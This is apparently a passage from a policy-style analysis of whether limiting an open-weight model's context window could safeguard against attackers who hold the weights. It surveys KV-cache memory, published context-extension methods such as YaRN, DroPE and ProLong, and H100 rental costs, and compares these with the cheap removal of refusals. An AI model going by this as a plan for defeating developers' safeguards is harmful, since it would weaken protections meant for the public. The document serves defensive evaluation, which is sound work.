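bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

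The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, by the specifications in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). With 16-bit values, which take two bytes each, the sum is:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB

*KV-LTM* (2026) lists the same figure for Llama 3.3 70B. A 4,096-token context therefore takes 1.25 GiB, and a 131,072-token context takes 40 GiB. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a GiB is about 1.07 billion.)

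The model's 70 billion parameters take 140 GB at the same precision. An H100, the Nvidia processor on which Meta trained Llama 3, has 80 GB of memory. Two of them can hold the weights and leave 20 GB free, which is more than enough for the short context but less than half of what the long one needs. The attacker would have to rent a third H100, store the numbers less precisely, or move part of the cache to slower memory. Each conversation also needs its own cache, so ten agents working in parallel with full windows would need 400 GiB for their caches alone. Retraining only has to be done once for everyone who shares the modified weights, but each of them needs the extra memory whenever they run the model with a long context.

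The memory a context needs depends more on the model's design than on its size. In Llama 3 70B, 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads, which is called grouped-query attention. Without this sharing, the long context would take 320 GiB. The much smaller Llama 2 13B doesn't share key-value heads. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts its cache at 0.82 MB per token, about two and a half times that of Llama 3 70B.

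Newer models have shrunk the cache much further. DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed vector per layer for each token instead of separate keys and values for each head. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that storing all the keys and values would take 57 times as much memory. In Qwen3.6-27B and ZGCM-1, only the full-attention layers need a cache that grows with the context. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares cached entries between layers and stores them at four-bit precision.

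| Model | Growing cache per token | At 131,072 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 327,680 bytes | 40 GiB | *KV-LTM* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 bytes | 8.6 GiB | *KV-LTM* |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 bytes | 8 GiB | *Minima-KV* |
| ZGCM-1 | 20,480 bytes | 2.5 GiB | *ZGCM-1* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.11 GiB | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

The table leaves out sliding-window entries and recurrent summaries, since they don't grow with the text. The part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache that does grow would still be under 1 GB at a million tokens. DeepSeek reports that increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. The model's size is the greater obstacle for an attacker. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, which would fill 276 GB even at four bits each, and the attacker needs that much memory for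 a short context too.

Memory requirements therefore hinder an attacker who lengthens the context of an older design, but they are a weak barrier in an efficient one. A developer could in principle choose a design that uses more memory than necessary, but lawful users would also have to pay for that memory, and they could easily choose a competitor's model.

### What a developer could rely on

Of the three kinds of limit, only an architectural one could plausibly serve as a safeguard against someone who holds the weights, and only if the model is built from recurrent layers with no full attention. A configured limit offers no protection, and a short trained length only delays an attacker, for a time that depends on how good the published extension methods are. To get past the recurrent design's limit, an attacker would have to rebuild part of the network and train the new part. The effort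 required would depend on how much of the old model still worked afterwards.

Even then, the limit would restrict what the model can recall, not how long it can keep working. A recurrent model accepts text of any length and carries forward a rough summary, which may be enough for tasks where the latest results matter more than the exact wording of earlier ones.

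## Methods for lengthening a model's context

An attacker can lengthen a model's context with methods that engineers have published since 2023, often with code. Most change the position numbers a model gives its tokens and then train the model briefly on the new numbers.

The early methods kept models from failing on long text. In later tests, many of the resulting models made little use of the extra text. An attacker gains little from a 100,000-token window if most of the text in it doesn't affect the model's output.

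### Shrinking the positions

A model with rotary positions breaks down past its trained length partly because its slowest pairs of numbers rotate to angles it never trained on. Position interpolation, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2023, keeps the angles in the familiar range by shrinking every position number. For a trained length L and a longer target length L′, the token at position m gets the new position

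m × L / L′

Position interpolation extends the first LLaMA's context from 2,048 tokens to 32,768 by dividing every position by 16. The end of the text then falls at position 2,048, and neighbouring tokens are a sixteenth of a position apart. RoPE can handle fractional positions because it only uses a position to set an angle. But the model needs some training to tell tokens apart well by these much smaller differences in angle.

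Chen and colleagues also proved that attention scores at these in-between positions stay close to the scores at the whole-number positions on either side. Their bound on the deviation is about 600 times smaller than the earlier bound on scores past the trained length. Both bounds describe worst cases, so their ratio doesn't measure how much better the method works in practice.

Even before further training, shrinking LLaMA 7B's positions to fit an 8,192-token window lowered its perplexity at that length from more than 1,000 to below 20. After 200 training steps, it predicted text better than the original had at 2,048 tokens. After 1,000 steps, a version extended to 32,768 tokens predicted better when given more text, with a perplexity of 6.77 at full length and 7.23 at 2,048 tokens. The original scored 7.20 at 2,048 tokens, so performance on short text barely declined.

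At the longest lengths, each of the thousand steps processed 128 texts of up to 32,768 tokens, for a total of about 4.2 billion tokens. The team used 128 A100 processors, mainly because long texts take so much memory. Extending all but the largest model to 8,192 tokens took 32 processors and about half a billion tokens.

The choice of training text made little difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model only had to adapt to the new window, not acquire knowledge. If so, a short trained length is more like a refusal than like missing biology knowledge, because most of the ability is already in the weights. That would weaken the cost asymmetry. However, they relied mainly on perplexity, which later work showed to be a weak test.

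Just before the Meta paper came out, a hobbyist called kaiokendev published the same idea in a blog post, extending a model's context window from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. Users of Reddit and GitHub soon found that LoRA training, which takes little compute, seemed to work too.

### Treating fast and slow rotations differently

Position interpolation slows the rotation of every pair of dimensions by the same factor, including the fast pairs that distinguish neighbouring tokens. NTK-aware scaling, which also first appeared in a Reddit post in June 2023, raises the RoPE base instead. This slows the slowest pairs by about the full factor and leaves the fastest almost unchanged.

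YaRN, which Peng and colleagues published that September, sorts the pairs more explicitly. If s is the factor by which the window grows, YaRN changes each pair's speed as follows:

new speed = old speed × ((1 − κ)/s + κ)

The value of κ depends on how many turns the pair completes within the trained length. It is 0 for pairs that complete less than one turn, so YaRN slows them by the full factor. It rises gradually for pairs that complete between 1 and 32 turns. Pairs that complete more than 32 turns have a κ of 1 and keep their original speed, since they have already passed through every angle in training and a longer text won't add new ones.

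For Llama 2, which has a trained length of 4,096 tokens, the wavelength formula leaves 21 of the 64 pairs unchanged, fully slows the 18 that never complete a turn in training, and places the other 25 in between. This method extended Llama 2's context to 128,000 tokens using a tiny fraction of its original training data.

Zhang, Li and Liu (2024), in *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples*, used much less training data to extend the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. They trained on long English conversations, 100 of which amount to at most 1.6 million tokens. They scored their models on 12 tasks from LongBench, a collection of question-answering, summarising and other exercises on long texts, rather than relying on the usual tests of perplexity and finding a hidden number.

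Developers preparing a model for release have generally trained for longer. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on an open-weight Chinese model, describes raising the RoPE base from 50,000 to 1,000,000 and moving from 4,000-token to 32,000-token texts for about the last 9% of training steps. Half the data in that phase was still shorter than 4,096 tokens. Training ran only 40% slower at eight times the length.

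### No training at all, and two million tokens

SelfExtend, from *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024), lengthens a model's context without changing its weights. It replaces distances between tokens that the model wasn't trained on with shorter distances that it was trained on. The software divides the distance to faraway tokens by a group size and rounds down. With a group size of 8, distances from 4,000 to 4,007 all become 500. Nearby tokens keep their exact distances because word order matters most there.

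This makes positions less precise, since the model can't tell from the distance which of those eight tokens came first. Larger groups extend the window further but lose more of the token order, and performance falls, so the method cannot extend a window indefinitely. *Extending LLM Context Window with Adaptive Grouped Positional Encoding* (2025) refined the idea by letting the groups grow with distance. An attacker can use either method by changing only how the software runs the model.

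*LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended models' context windows to 2,048,000 tokens. It used a computer search, rather than a formula, to find a separate scaling for each pair of dimensions. The models were trained for up to 1,000 steps on texts of at most 256,000 tokens, so the last eightfold increase came from rescaling positions, without training at the final length.

Extending a model's context with LongRoPE made it somewhat worse at short texts, so the researchers readjusted it at 8,000 tokens. According to Synced (2024), a technology news site, perplexity stayed low up to 2,048,000 tokens, and the model found a hidden passkey more than 90% of the time. Microsoft used LongRoPE in the 128,000-token versions of its Phi-3 models.

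Developers have since made these methods standard practice or improved on them. The methods established that a RoPE model can accept text far beyond its trained length without producing gibberish.

### Testing whether a model uses its window

Perplexity doesn't measure how much of the text a model uses. Most words are predictable from the few hundred before them, so a model can ignore everything further back and still achieve low perplexity. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that models with too low a RoPE base keep low perplexity on long text but lose the ability to retrieve information from far back. The paper derives a minimum base for each context length.

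Gelberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem with YaRN. They ran a model on texts up to twice its trained length, once using YaRN without further training and once with the text simply cropped to fit. In both cases, perplexity held steady but the model failed to find information far from the question. YaRN had lengthened the window but did little to help the model use the additional text.

The needle-in-a-haystack test measures retrieval directly. In Gelberg and colleagues' version, the haystack is an excerpt from essays by the investor Paul Graham, and the needle is a sentence that assigns a seven-digit "magic number" to a made-up name such as "elite-butterfly". The model reads the whole text and must give the number. Testers move the needle to different depths and average the results. Harder versions hide four needles and ask for one or several at once.

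A model that fails the needle test can't use its window, but passing proves much less, because the needle is unrelated to the surrounding essays and the model only has to copy it. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) added tasks in which a model follows a chain of references through a text, collects information scattered across it, or answers questions despite distracting passages. They tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all had perfect scores on the ordinary needle test, and nearly all got worse on the other tasks as the text grew. Some failed to ignore distractors, while others copied passages without answering or relied on what they had learned in training.

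Scores at 128,000 tokens varied widely among models of that year. GPT-4o scored 93.3 out of 100 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 81.3, but Mistral-Nemo scored only 22.7, although its developer advertised a window of that length. RULER scores for the open-weight models of 2026 are hard to find, so these figures shouldn't be taken to show what current models can do. Researchers distinguish a model's advertised window from its effective context length, the length up to which it uses its input well, because of gaps like Mistral-Nemo's.

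### Training on long documents

Gao, Wettig and colleagues wrote in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) that methods with minimal training, such as position interpolation and YaRN, fail even the needle test, and that a model needs billions of tokens of long documents to learn the task robustly. Chen and colleagues had reported good results on a similar test, finding a passkey. That test is easier, since a passkey usually sits in repetitive filler, where it stands out more than a number in an essay does.

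Gao and colleagues considered even the needle test too easy. Fu and colleagues had earlier claimed that training on half a billion tokens was enough for a model to recall facts from long text. When Gao's team trained Llama 3 8B on ten times as many tokens of the same kind of data, the model scored a perfect 100 on the needle test. But it scored 23.1 on ranking documents by relevance, compared with 37.0 for Meta's own long-context Llama 3.1 8B.

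To find something better, the team trained Llama 3 8B repeatedly on 5 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. Several of the results bear on what an attacker would need:

- Changing the positions and training on long text work best together. With Llama 3's original RoPE base, the model averaged 29.1 on long tasks after training. With a base 16 times larger and the same data, it averaged 54.6.
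- The data should include short text. A mix of 60% long documents and 40% short ones gave the best average. With long documents only, perplexity kept improving while performance on actual tasks fell.
- The last stage, in which the model learns to follow instructions, needs no long examples. Ordinary short conversations worked as well as or better than long artificial ones.

Long documents aren't scarce either. The team joined all the files of each software project into one text, which yielded nearly 99 billion tokens of documents at least 64,000 tokens long. Books supplied another 33 billion.

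The final model, ProLong, started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which had an 8,000-token window. It trained on 20 billion tokens in sequences of 64,000, then on another 20 billion in sequences of up to 512,000, and finally on a billion tokens of short conversations. The first stage took 2,200 hours of H100 processor time and the second took 12,200, over five times as much for the same number of tokens.

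On HELMET, a broad set of realistic long-text tasks, ProLong averaged 49.4 at 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46.5, although Meta had used twenty times as many tokens to lengthen its context. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 49.7 and GPT-4o averaged 64.8. After the same conversational training, ProLong was about as good at short tasks as the model it started from.

ProLong scored 71.9 on RULER, below Llama 3.1 8B's 81.3. Gao and colleagues consider RULER unreliable and point out that the larger Llama scored below the smaller one on it. Their complaint is fair, but discounting RULER also favors their own model, and whether ProLong beats Meta's model depends on which benchmark one trusts.

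The hardest test used pairs of contradictory claims about recently published novels. A model has to judge both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing scores 25%. On books under 75,000 tokens, ProLong scored 28.4% and GPT-4o 55.6%. After forty billion tokens of training, the small model was good at finding things in long texts but could barely reason about a whole book. Some of that weakness must come from the model's size, which no method for lengthening context changes.

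More recent work also found that training a model on long text doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Shuffle the Context* (2026) found that after standard fine-tuning at the target length, accuracy still depended strongly on where the relevant evidence appeared in the input. The paper reduces this dependence with an extra training objective.

### Removing the positions

DroPE takes a trained model, removes RoPE rather than rescaling it, and then trains the model a little more at its original context length. Gelberg and colleagues, most of them at the Japanese company Sakana AI, published the method in December 2025, and it appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

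The DroPE team argues that rescaling is bound to disturb long-range retrieval. An attention head that always attends to the previous word relies mostly on the fast pairs, which YaRN leaves alone, while heads that search for particular content rely on the slow pairs. Any rescaling that keeps the slow pairs within the angles seen in training has to slow them by the full factor, and this changes the angle most for distant tokens. It therefore most disrupts the heads that would find a distant fact. Training on long texts can repair these heads, but the team wanted to avoid that expense.

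A trained model without position encodings can still recover the order of its tokens, because the number of tokens each one can attend to depends on its position. The first token can attend only to itself, while the thousandth can attend to a thousand tokens.

However, it learns to do so slowly. At the start of training, attention without RoPE spreads almost evenly over all earlier tokens, and Gelberg and colleagues proved a limit on how strongly training can at first push it away from that even spread. They therefore keep RoPE for most of the training and remove it late. A model of about half a billion parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 21.72 with RoPE throughout and 23.77 without it. Removing RoPE for only the last 2 billion tokens gave a perplexity of 21.73, nearly the same as keeping it throughout.

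This model was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The team tested it at 2,048 on three needle tasks, with 500 trials each, and compared it with three ways of rescaling RoPE and three other architectures. When the task was to find one of four hidden numbers, DroPE succeeded in 41.6% of trials, compared with 36.2% for a model trained without positional embeddings from the start, 19.4% for NTK-aware scaling and 0.5% for YaRN. DroPE also scored highest on the other two tasks, but with only 28.0% and 23.3%. Position interpolation scored zero on all three.

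The more relevant experiments for open-weight models started from finished ones. SmolLM-360M is a small open model that its developers trained on 600 billion tokens at a length of 2,048. Gelberg and colleagues removed its RoPE and retrained it with budgets of roughly 30, 60 and 120 billion tokens. It recovered 95% of its original performance on ordinary short tasks within 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of its pretraining. They then ran the single-needle test at longer lengths, with these success rates in per cent:

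| Method | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| LongRoPE2, a successor to LongRoPE | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

DroPE's lead grows with context length, as the team's account of rescaling would predict. At eight times the trained length, DroPE still found the needle about half the time, while YaRN almost never did.

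The team also treated two larger models, SmolLM-1.7B and Llama 2 7B, with 20 billion tokens each. They tested all three on tasks from LongBench, some of them more than 80 times as long as SmolLM's trained length. Higher scores are better:

| Model and tasks | Unmodified | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M, all of LongBench | 2.6 | 12.2 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| SmolLM-1.7B, three tasks | 3.1 | 18.5 | 16.2 | 21.5 |
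| Llama 2 7B, three tasks | 20.0 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 26.1 |

The small model's result on the full LongBench benchmark is much less impressive than its needle scores, with DroPE beating YaRN by less than a point. The paper gives more prominence to an average over four LongBench tasks and the needle test, on which DroPE scored 30.5 and YaRN 19.9. The improvement for Llama 2 7B is clearer, but it comes from three tasks, and the unmodified model already scored 20.0 on them.

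### What DroPE's results leave open

Gelberg and colleagues compared a DroPE model that had received 20 billion or more extra tokens of training with rescaled models that had received none. That is a reasonable test of their claim that DroPE works without long training texts, but it doesn't show which method works better for the same amount of compute. An attacker with enough compute to train on 20 billion tokens could also use it to train a model with YaRN on long documents. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), training a model on changed positions works better than changing them only when it runs.

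DroPE's training budget is also easy to understate. Gelberg and colleagues say in Sakana AI's announcement that the method uses less than 1% of a model's pretraining budget. The 20 billion tokens used for SmolLM-1.7B were 2% of its pretraining tokens, and the smallest of the three budgets for SmolLM-360M was 5%. The paper gives 0.5% for Llama 2 7B, assuming that Meta trained the model on 4 trillion tokens. Meta reported 2 trillion, which makes the share 1%.

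DroPE still requires tuning one constant for the longer length. It multiplies every attention score so that softmax doesn't spread its weight too thinly over a longer text. For SmolLM-360M, the constant is 1 + 0.103 × ln(s), where s is the extension factor, or about 1.21 at eight times the trained length. The researchers tuned it on held-out text at the target length, which takes far less work than training but does require some long text.

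DroPE's decline from 74.9% to 52.2% also suggests that position still causes problems after RoPE is removed. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* traced a similar failure to positions that models form internally and proposed stretching those positions in one early layer, again without training. Nobody appears to have combined this method with DroPE.

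There seems to be no published replication of DroPE's length results, and no test on a model larger than 7 billion parameters. *Massive Activations in DroPE*, an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, compared the internal activations of Llama 2 7B with and without RoPE. It found that the DroPE version depended less on a few very large values, but it didn't test longer texts.

### Designs that extend more easily

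Other recent methods try to prepare a model for unfamiliar lengths from the outset. One approach trains on short texts but numbers their tokens as if they came from a much longer text. *PoSE* (2023) skipped positions so that a short text contained some of the large distances found in a long one, but the developer still had to choose a maximum length in advance. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) removes that requirement by using random fractional positions during training, so that positions at any later length resemble those seen in training. In a test of common-sense reasoning, models trained this way did about as well on unseen lengths as ordinary models did on lengths they had trained on.

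In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) rotate only some pairs of numbers in each query and key, and rotate those quickly. The rotating pairs pass through every angle even in short training texts, and the other numbers never rotate, so longer inputs introduce no unfamiliar angles. They tested models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on LongBench and RULER, and report that the design works on longer inputs without further training.

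Such designs could help an attacker retrain a model, but one that already uses ordinary RoPE would first need to adapt to the new scheme.

### DroPE and ProLong compared

Gao and colleagues said that a model needs billions of training tokens, drawn from long documents, to use a long window well. DroPE doesn't contradict the need for billions of tokens, since Gelberg and colleagues used 20 billion on Llama 2 7B, the same number that the first stage of ProLong used on a model of almost the same size.

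DroPE provides real but limited evidence that extending a model's context doesn't require long documents. After training only on 2,048-token texts, SmolLM-360M found 52% of the needles in 16,384-token texts, so it had clearly learned to use text beyond its old window. But 52% is far below a perfect score, and Gao and colleagues considered even a perfect score too easy to achieve to mean much. SmolLM-360M is very small, and a larger model might do better. Gelberg and colleagues didn't report needle scores for Llama 2 7B, or run the harder tests on which ProLong succeeded.

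Training on longer texts also appears to help in its own right. Starting from a model that had finished ProLong's first stage, Gao and colleagues trained one version on 4 billion more tokens in 64,000-token sequences and another on the same number in sequences of up to 512,000. When both were tested at 64,000 tokens, the version trained on longer sequences scored 32.9 against 28.0 on ranking documents and 98.5 against 95.0 on recall. In *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise found that training on longer texts reduced uncertainty in the model's attention, which led to fewer retrieval errors. Both results concern models that keep RoPE, so they may not apply after DroPE has removed it.

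The compute an attacker would save by training on short texts depends on the window they want. InternLM2's training slowed by 40% when its window grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the saving would be moderate at 32,000 tokens. It could be large at 512,000 tokens, where ProLong's training used the most compute. Nobody has shown that a DroPE model can retrieve reliably at such lengths.

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one using DroPE and the other using long documents, and then test both on RULER and HELMET. Until someone does that, ProLong remains the better evidence of what an attacker could achieve. Gao and colleagues extended the context window of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. They published the code, the data and the finished model, so anyone who wants a long-context version can download theirs.

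## What it costs to undo each kind of limit

The third premise of the case for a context limit is that lengthening the window costs an attacker far more than removing the refusals. Papers on extending the window mostly report tokens, or hours on whatever processor the team had. Comparing these figures with the cost of removing refusals and of training a new model requires a common unit, and the simplest is the rental price of an H100.

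### Counting the operations

When a model with N parameters reads a token, it uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations. In each layer, attention adds about 4 × width operations for every earlier token, where width is how many numbers the layer uses to represent a token. The average token has half the text before it, so attention averages 2 × width × length operations per token in each layer, where length is the number of tokens in the text. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) uses the same two terms to count the operations of the largest Llama 3 model.

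Training also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations as reading. Tripling both terms gives:

operations per token ≈ 6N + 6 × layers × width × length

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For training on texts of 65,536 tokens, the two terms are:

6 × 8 billion = 4.8 × 10^10

6 × 32 × 4,096 × 65,536 = 5.2 × 10^10

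Each token therefore takes about 10^11 operations, half of them for attention. At 512,000 tokens, attention would take eight times as many operations per token, which is why training on very long texts takes so much compute.

An H100 can in theory perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. Meta achieved 41 to 43% of that when training its largest model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the same range for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. At roughly that rate, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training on a billion tokens takes about 70 hours on one H100. Training on 40 billion, the number Gao and colleagues used for ProLong, takes about 2,800 hours, or two weeks on a machine with eight H100s.

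### Putting a price on it

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The company's broader index, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, was about $2.80 an hour. Someone who rents a few processors without a contract may pay more. According to IntuitionLabs, the cloud companies Lambda and Runpod both listed H100s at $3.99 an hour in October 2026, and Amazon charged $6.88.

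At $2.80 an hour, the formula gives these prices for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and for the 70-billion one, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192:

| Step | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals (Volkov's experiments) | Free | Under $2.50 |
| Extending the context with 1 billion tokens | $200 | $1,300 |
| Extending the context with 40 billion tokens | $7,800 | $53,000 |
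| Pretraining anew on 15 trillion tokens | $1.6 million | $13 million |

The extension rows are based on texts of 65,536 tokens, and the pretraining row is based on texts of 8,192 tokens. Fifteen trillion tokens is roughly the amount Meta used to train Llama 3.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, lengthening the context costs between 500 and 20,000 times as much as removing the refusals. The third premise therefore holds as a ratio, but the amounts are small compared with the cost of the model. Even with 40 billion tokens, extension takes about half a per cent of the compute used for pretraining. A ransomware group could easily spend $53,000 on extension, though a teenager acting on a whim probably wouldn't.

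### Checking the estimate against real cases

The formula somewhat underestimates training time. For ProLong's first stage, which used 20 billion tokens at a context length of 64,000, it gives 1,400 hours, but the training took 2,200. For the second stage, at up to 512,000 tokens, it gives 6,400 hours, but the training took 12,200. Much of the text in that stage was shorter than the maximum and needed less computation, so the processors must have worked well below 40% of their peak. At $2.80 an hour, the first stage would cost about $6,200 and the two together about $40,000.

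The formula is more accurate for ordinary pretraining. For *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on 140 billion tokens of ordinary text and 10 billion tokens of long text. They estimate the total at 170,000 H100 hours, or about 6,500 per model, compared with the 6,000 the formula gives.

Earlier extensions cost much less than ProLong, partly because they targeted shorter context windows. In June 2023 the research group LMSYS Org released LongChat, which extended Meta's first LLaMA models from 2,048 tokens to 16,384. *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* puts the cost at about $300 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $700 for the 13-billion one, assuming $3 an hour for an A100, the H100's predecessor. The larger LongChat retrieved single lines from texts of up to 12,000 tokens about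 as well as GPT-3.5, but got worse as the text approached 16,000.

The same year, *LongLoRA* and *LongQLoRA* cut the hardware needed. *LongLoRA* (2023) reports extending Llama 2 7B to 100,000 tokens, or the 70-billion-parameter version to 32,000, on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. *LongQLoRA* (2023) used a single V100, an older GPU, to double the window of two smaller models to 8,192 tokens. Meta also extended Llama 2 itself with Code Llama, a 2023 version for programming, which raised the usable length from 4,096 to about 100,000 tokens.

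Llama 3 shows how quickly outsiders can extend a context window. Meta released it in April 2024 with a window of 8,192 tokens. By the end of that month, outsiders had made at least two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model with longer windows. Gradient, a company, made one with a window of 262,000 tokens. *Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight* (Zhang, Shao et al., 2024) describes another, which took eight hours on one machine to extend to 80,000 tokens.

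The machine had eight A800s, a variant of the A100, so the training took 64 processor-hours. Even at the H100's price of $2.80 an hour, that is about $180. Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals in 2023 on a similar budget of under $200, though their model was much larger.

Zhang and colleagues trained with a form of LoRA on 20,000 examples. Only 3,500 were long, and GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers for those. The $180 excludes the cost of using GPT-4.

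| Test | Original Llama 3 8B | Gradient, 262,000 tokens | Zhang and colleagues, 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench (varied long tasks) | 43.2 | 43.7 | 47.2 |
| Questions about whole books | 7.0 | 20.3 | 30.9 |
| MMLU (short exam questions) | 65.9 | 64.3 | 64.4 |

The original model could read only 8,000 tokens of each test, yet Gradient's version barely beat it on LongBench. The cheaper model did better on both long tests, with a large jump on books, from 7.0 to 30.9. But its training data consisted largely of questions about books and long papers, so that test overstates its ability. There is no comparison with ProLong on the same benchmark. A few hundred dollars clearly buys a model that can find and report things in a long text. It is much less certain that it buys more than that, since even ProLong reasoned poorly about novels.

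### Models that are hard to extend

All of these cases involve Llama models, which turn out to be unusually easy to extend. Bertsch and colleagues compared four design choices that developers make before pretraining:

- Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values.
- Sliding windows in three of every four layers.
- QK norm, which rescales queries and keys before the model compares them, usually to keep training stable.
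- Pretraining on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

Every model received the same data and the same extension to 64,000 tokens, and was then tested on part of HELMET at 32,000 tokens. The best model scored 56.4 and the worst 29.9.

Halving the pretraining context length lowered the score after extension by only one or two points on average, which is discouraging for a developer considering a short context as a safeguard. QK norm, combined with a change in where each layer normalises its numbers, lowered the score by about four to six points. The large drops came from combinations of design choices. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by about one point in a model without grouped-query attention, but by nine on average in models with it. The worst model had sliding windows, grouped-query attention and QK norm.

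More training didn't close the gap. Bertsch and colleagues extended three of the designs again with 1 billion and 50 billion tokens. After 50 billion, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama design had after 1 billion. By the formula, an attacker could spend up to $9,700 extending the worst design and get a lower score than $200 would buy with the Llama design. The gap between two of the designs also persisted when the team pretrained them on 2 trillion tokens, and three designs kept their ranking when the team switched to YaRN.

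Models' scores on short tasks barely predicted how well their context windows could be extended. This may be the most useful finding so far for anyone who wants a context limit to last, because a developer could in principle release a model that is good at short tasks but stays bad at long ones even after others try to extend it. Bertsch and colleagues were trying to help developers avoid this outcome, and nobody seems to have tested it as a safeguard.

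One reason for doubt is that even the worst model improved with extension. Another is that the tests held the design fixed, whereas an attacker could widen the sliding windows or try to train the QK norm away. Olmo 3 is a partial counterexample. It has sliding windows and QK norm, but its developers still extended the 32-billion-parameter version from 8,192 to 65,000 tokens and report long-context scores comparable to those of Qwen 2.5 32B and similar models.

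The extension used 100 billion tokens and took about a day on 1,024 H100s, including evaluations. At $2.80 per GPU-hour, that day would cost $69,000. The main pretraining took roughly forty times as many GPU-hours, so the extension was a small part of the total cost, even for a design that is hard to extend.

### Converting an architecture

A purely recurrent model keeps only a summary of what it has read, so an attacker who wanted exact recall would have to add attention layers and train them. In the closest published work, several teams have done the reverse, replacing most of the attention in trained transformers with recurrent layers (often called linear attention) to save memory.

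*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes the usual two-stage recipe, in which each new layer first learns to produce the same output as the attention layer it replaces, and the whole model then learns to match the original's next-token predictions. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) avoids expensive retraining by swapping in the layers one at a time and checking performance on the intended task after each swap. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) describes conversion as practical but still brittle. A recurrent layer has gates that control how fast it forgets and what it records, but a transformer has no settings to copy into them, so a converted model can use up much of its training recovering from a bad start.

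Some of this would carry over to an attacker converting recurrent layers back to full attention. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) starts the recurrent layers from the transformer's own query, key and value weights, so the two kinds of layer have matching parts. It also keeps full attention in only a few well-chosen layers, which suggests that an attacker might need to add only a few. The attacker also wouldn't have to set any forgetting gates, because full attention has none.

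But the recipe requires an original model that can already do what the new one should learn, and an attacker who starts from a recurrent model doesn't have one. Training the new attention layers to match the old outputs would only reproduce the recurrent model's failures of recall. The new layers would have to learn long-range recall from long documents, and there seems to be no published figure for how many tokens that takes.

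The cost of adding attention layers can only be bracketed. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports using 100 billion tokens to lengthen the context of a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes recurrent and full-attention layers. Counting only the 6N term, that training comes to 2,900 hours, or $8,200. That model's attention layers had been learning since the start of pretraining, so new ones would probably need more. An attacker wouldn't pay more than $1.6 million, the cost of pretraining a model of about that size from scratch. The true cost could be anywhere between these two figures, and a single careful experiment would narrow the range a great deal.

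Conversion can also disturb what a model learned after pretraining. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that its method, which trains on general web text, may weaken a model's instruction-following and alignment. An attacker would welcome the loss of refusals but would still need the model to follow instructions. They could restore that ability cheaply, since ProLong's last stage, a billion tokens of short conversations, would cost about $100.

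### What the prices leave out

The formula covers only one successful training run. Ettinger and colleagues say the single dollar figures that developers publish for large models similarly leave out repeated runs and evaluations. They estimate that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour, including crashes and several rounds of later training in which they had to try different settings.

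An attacker can avoid much of this expense by using published recipes. Gao and colleagues ran 5-billion-token trials to choose their data, each of which would cost about $970. Anyone who follows their recipe on a similar model can skip those trials. An attacker working with an unfamiliar design would have to repeat some of them, since Bertsch and colleagues found that a recipe that works well on Llama works much less well on the designs of Qwen 3 and Olmo 3.

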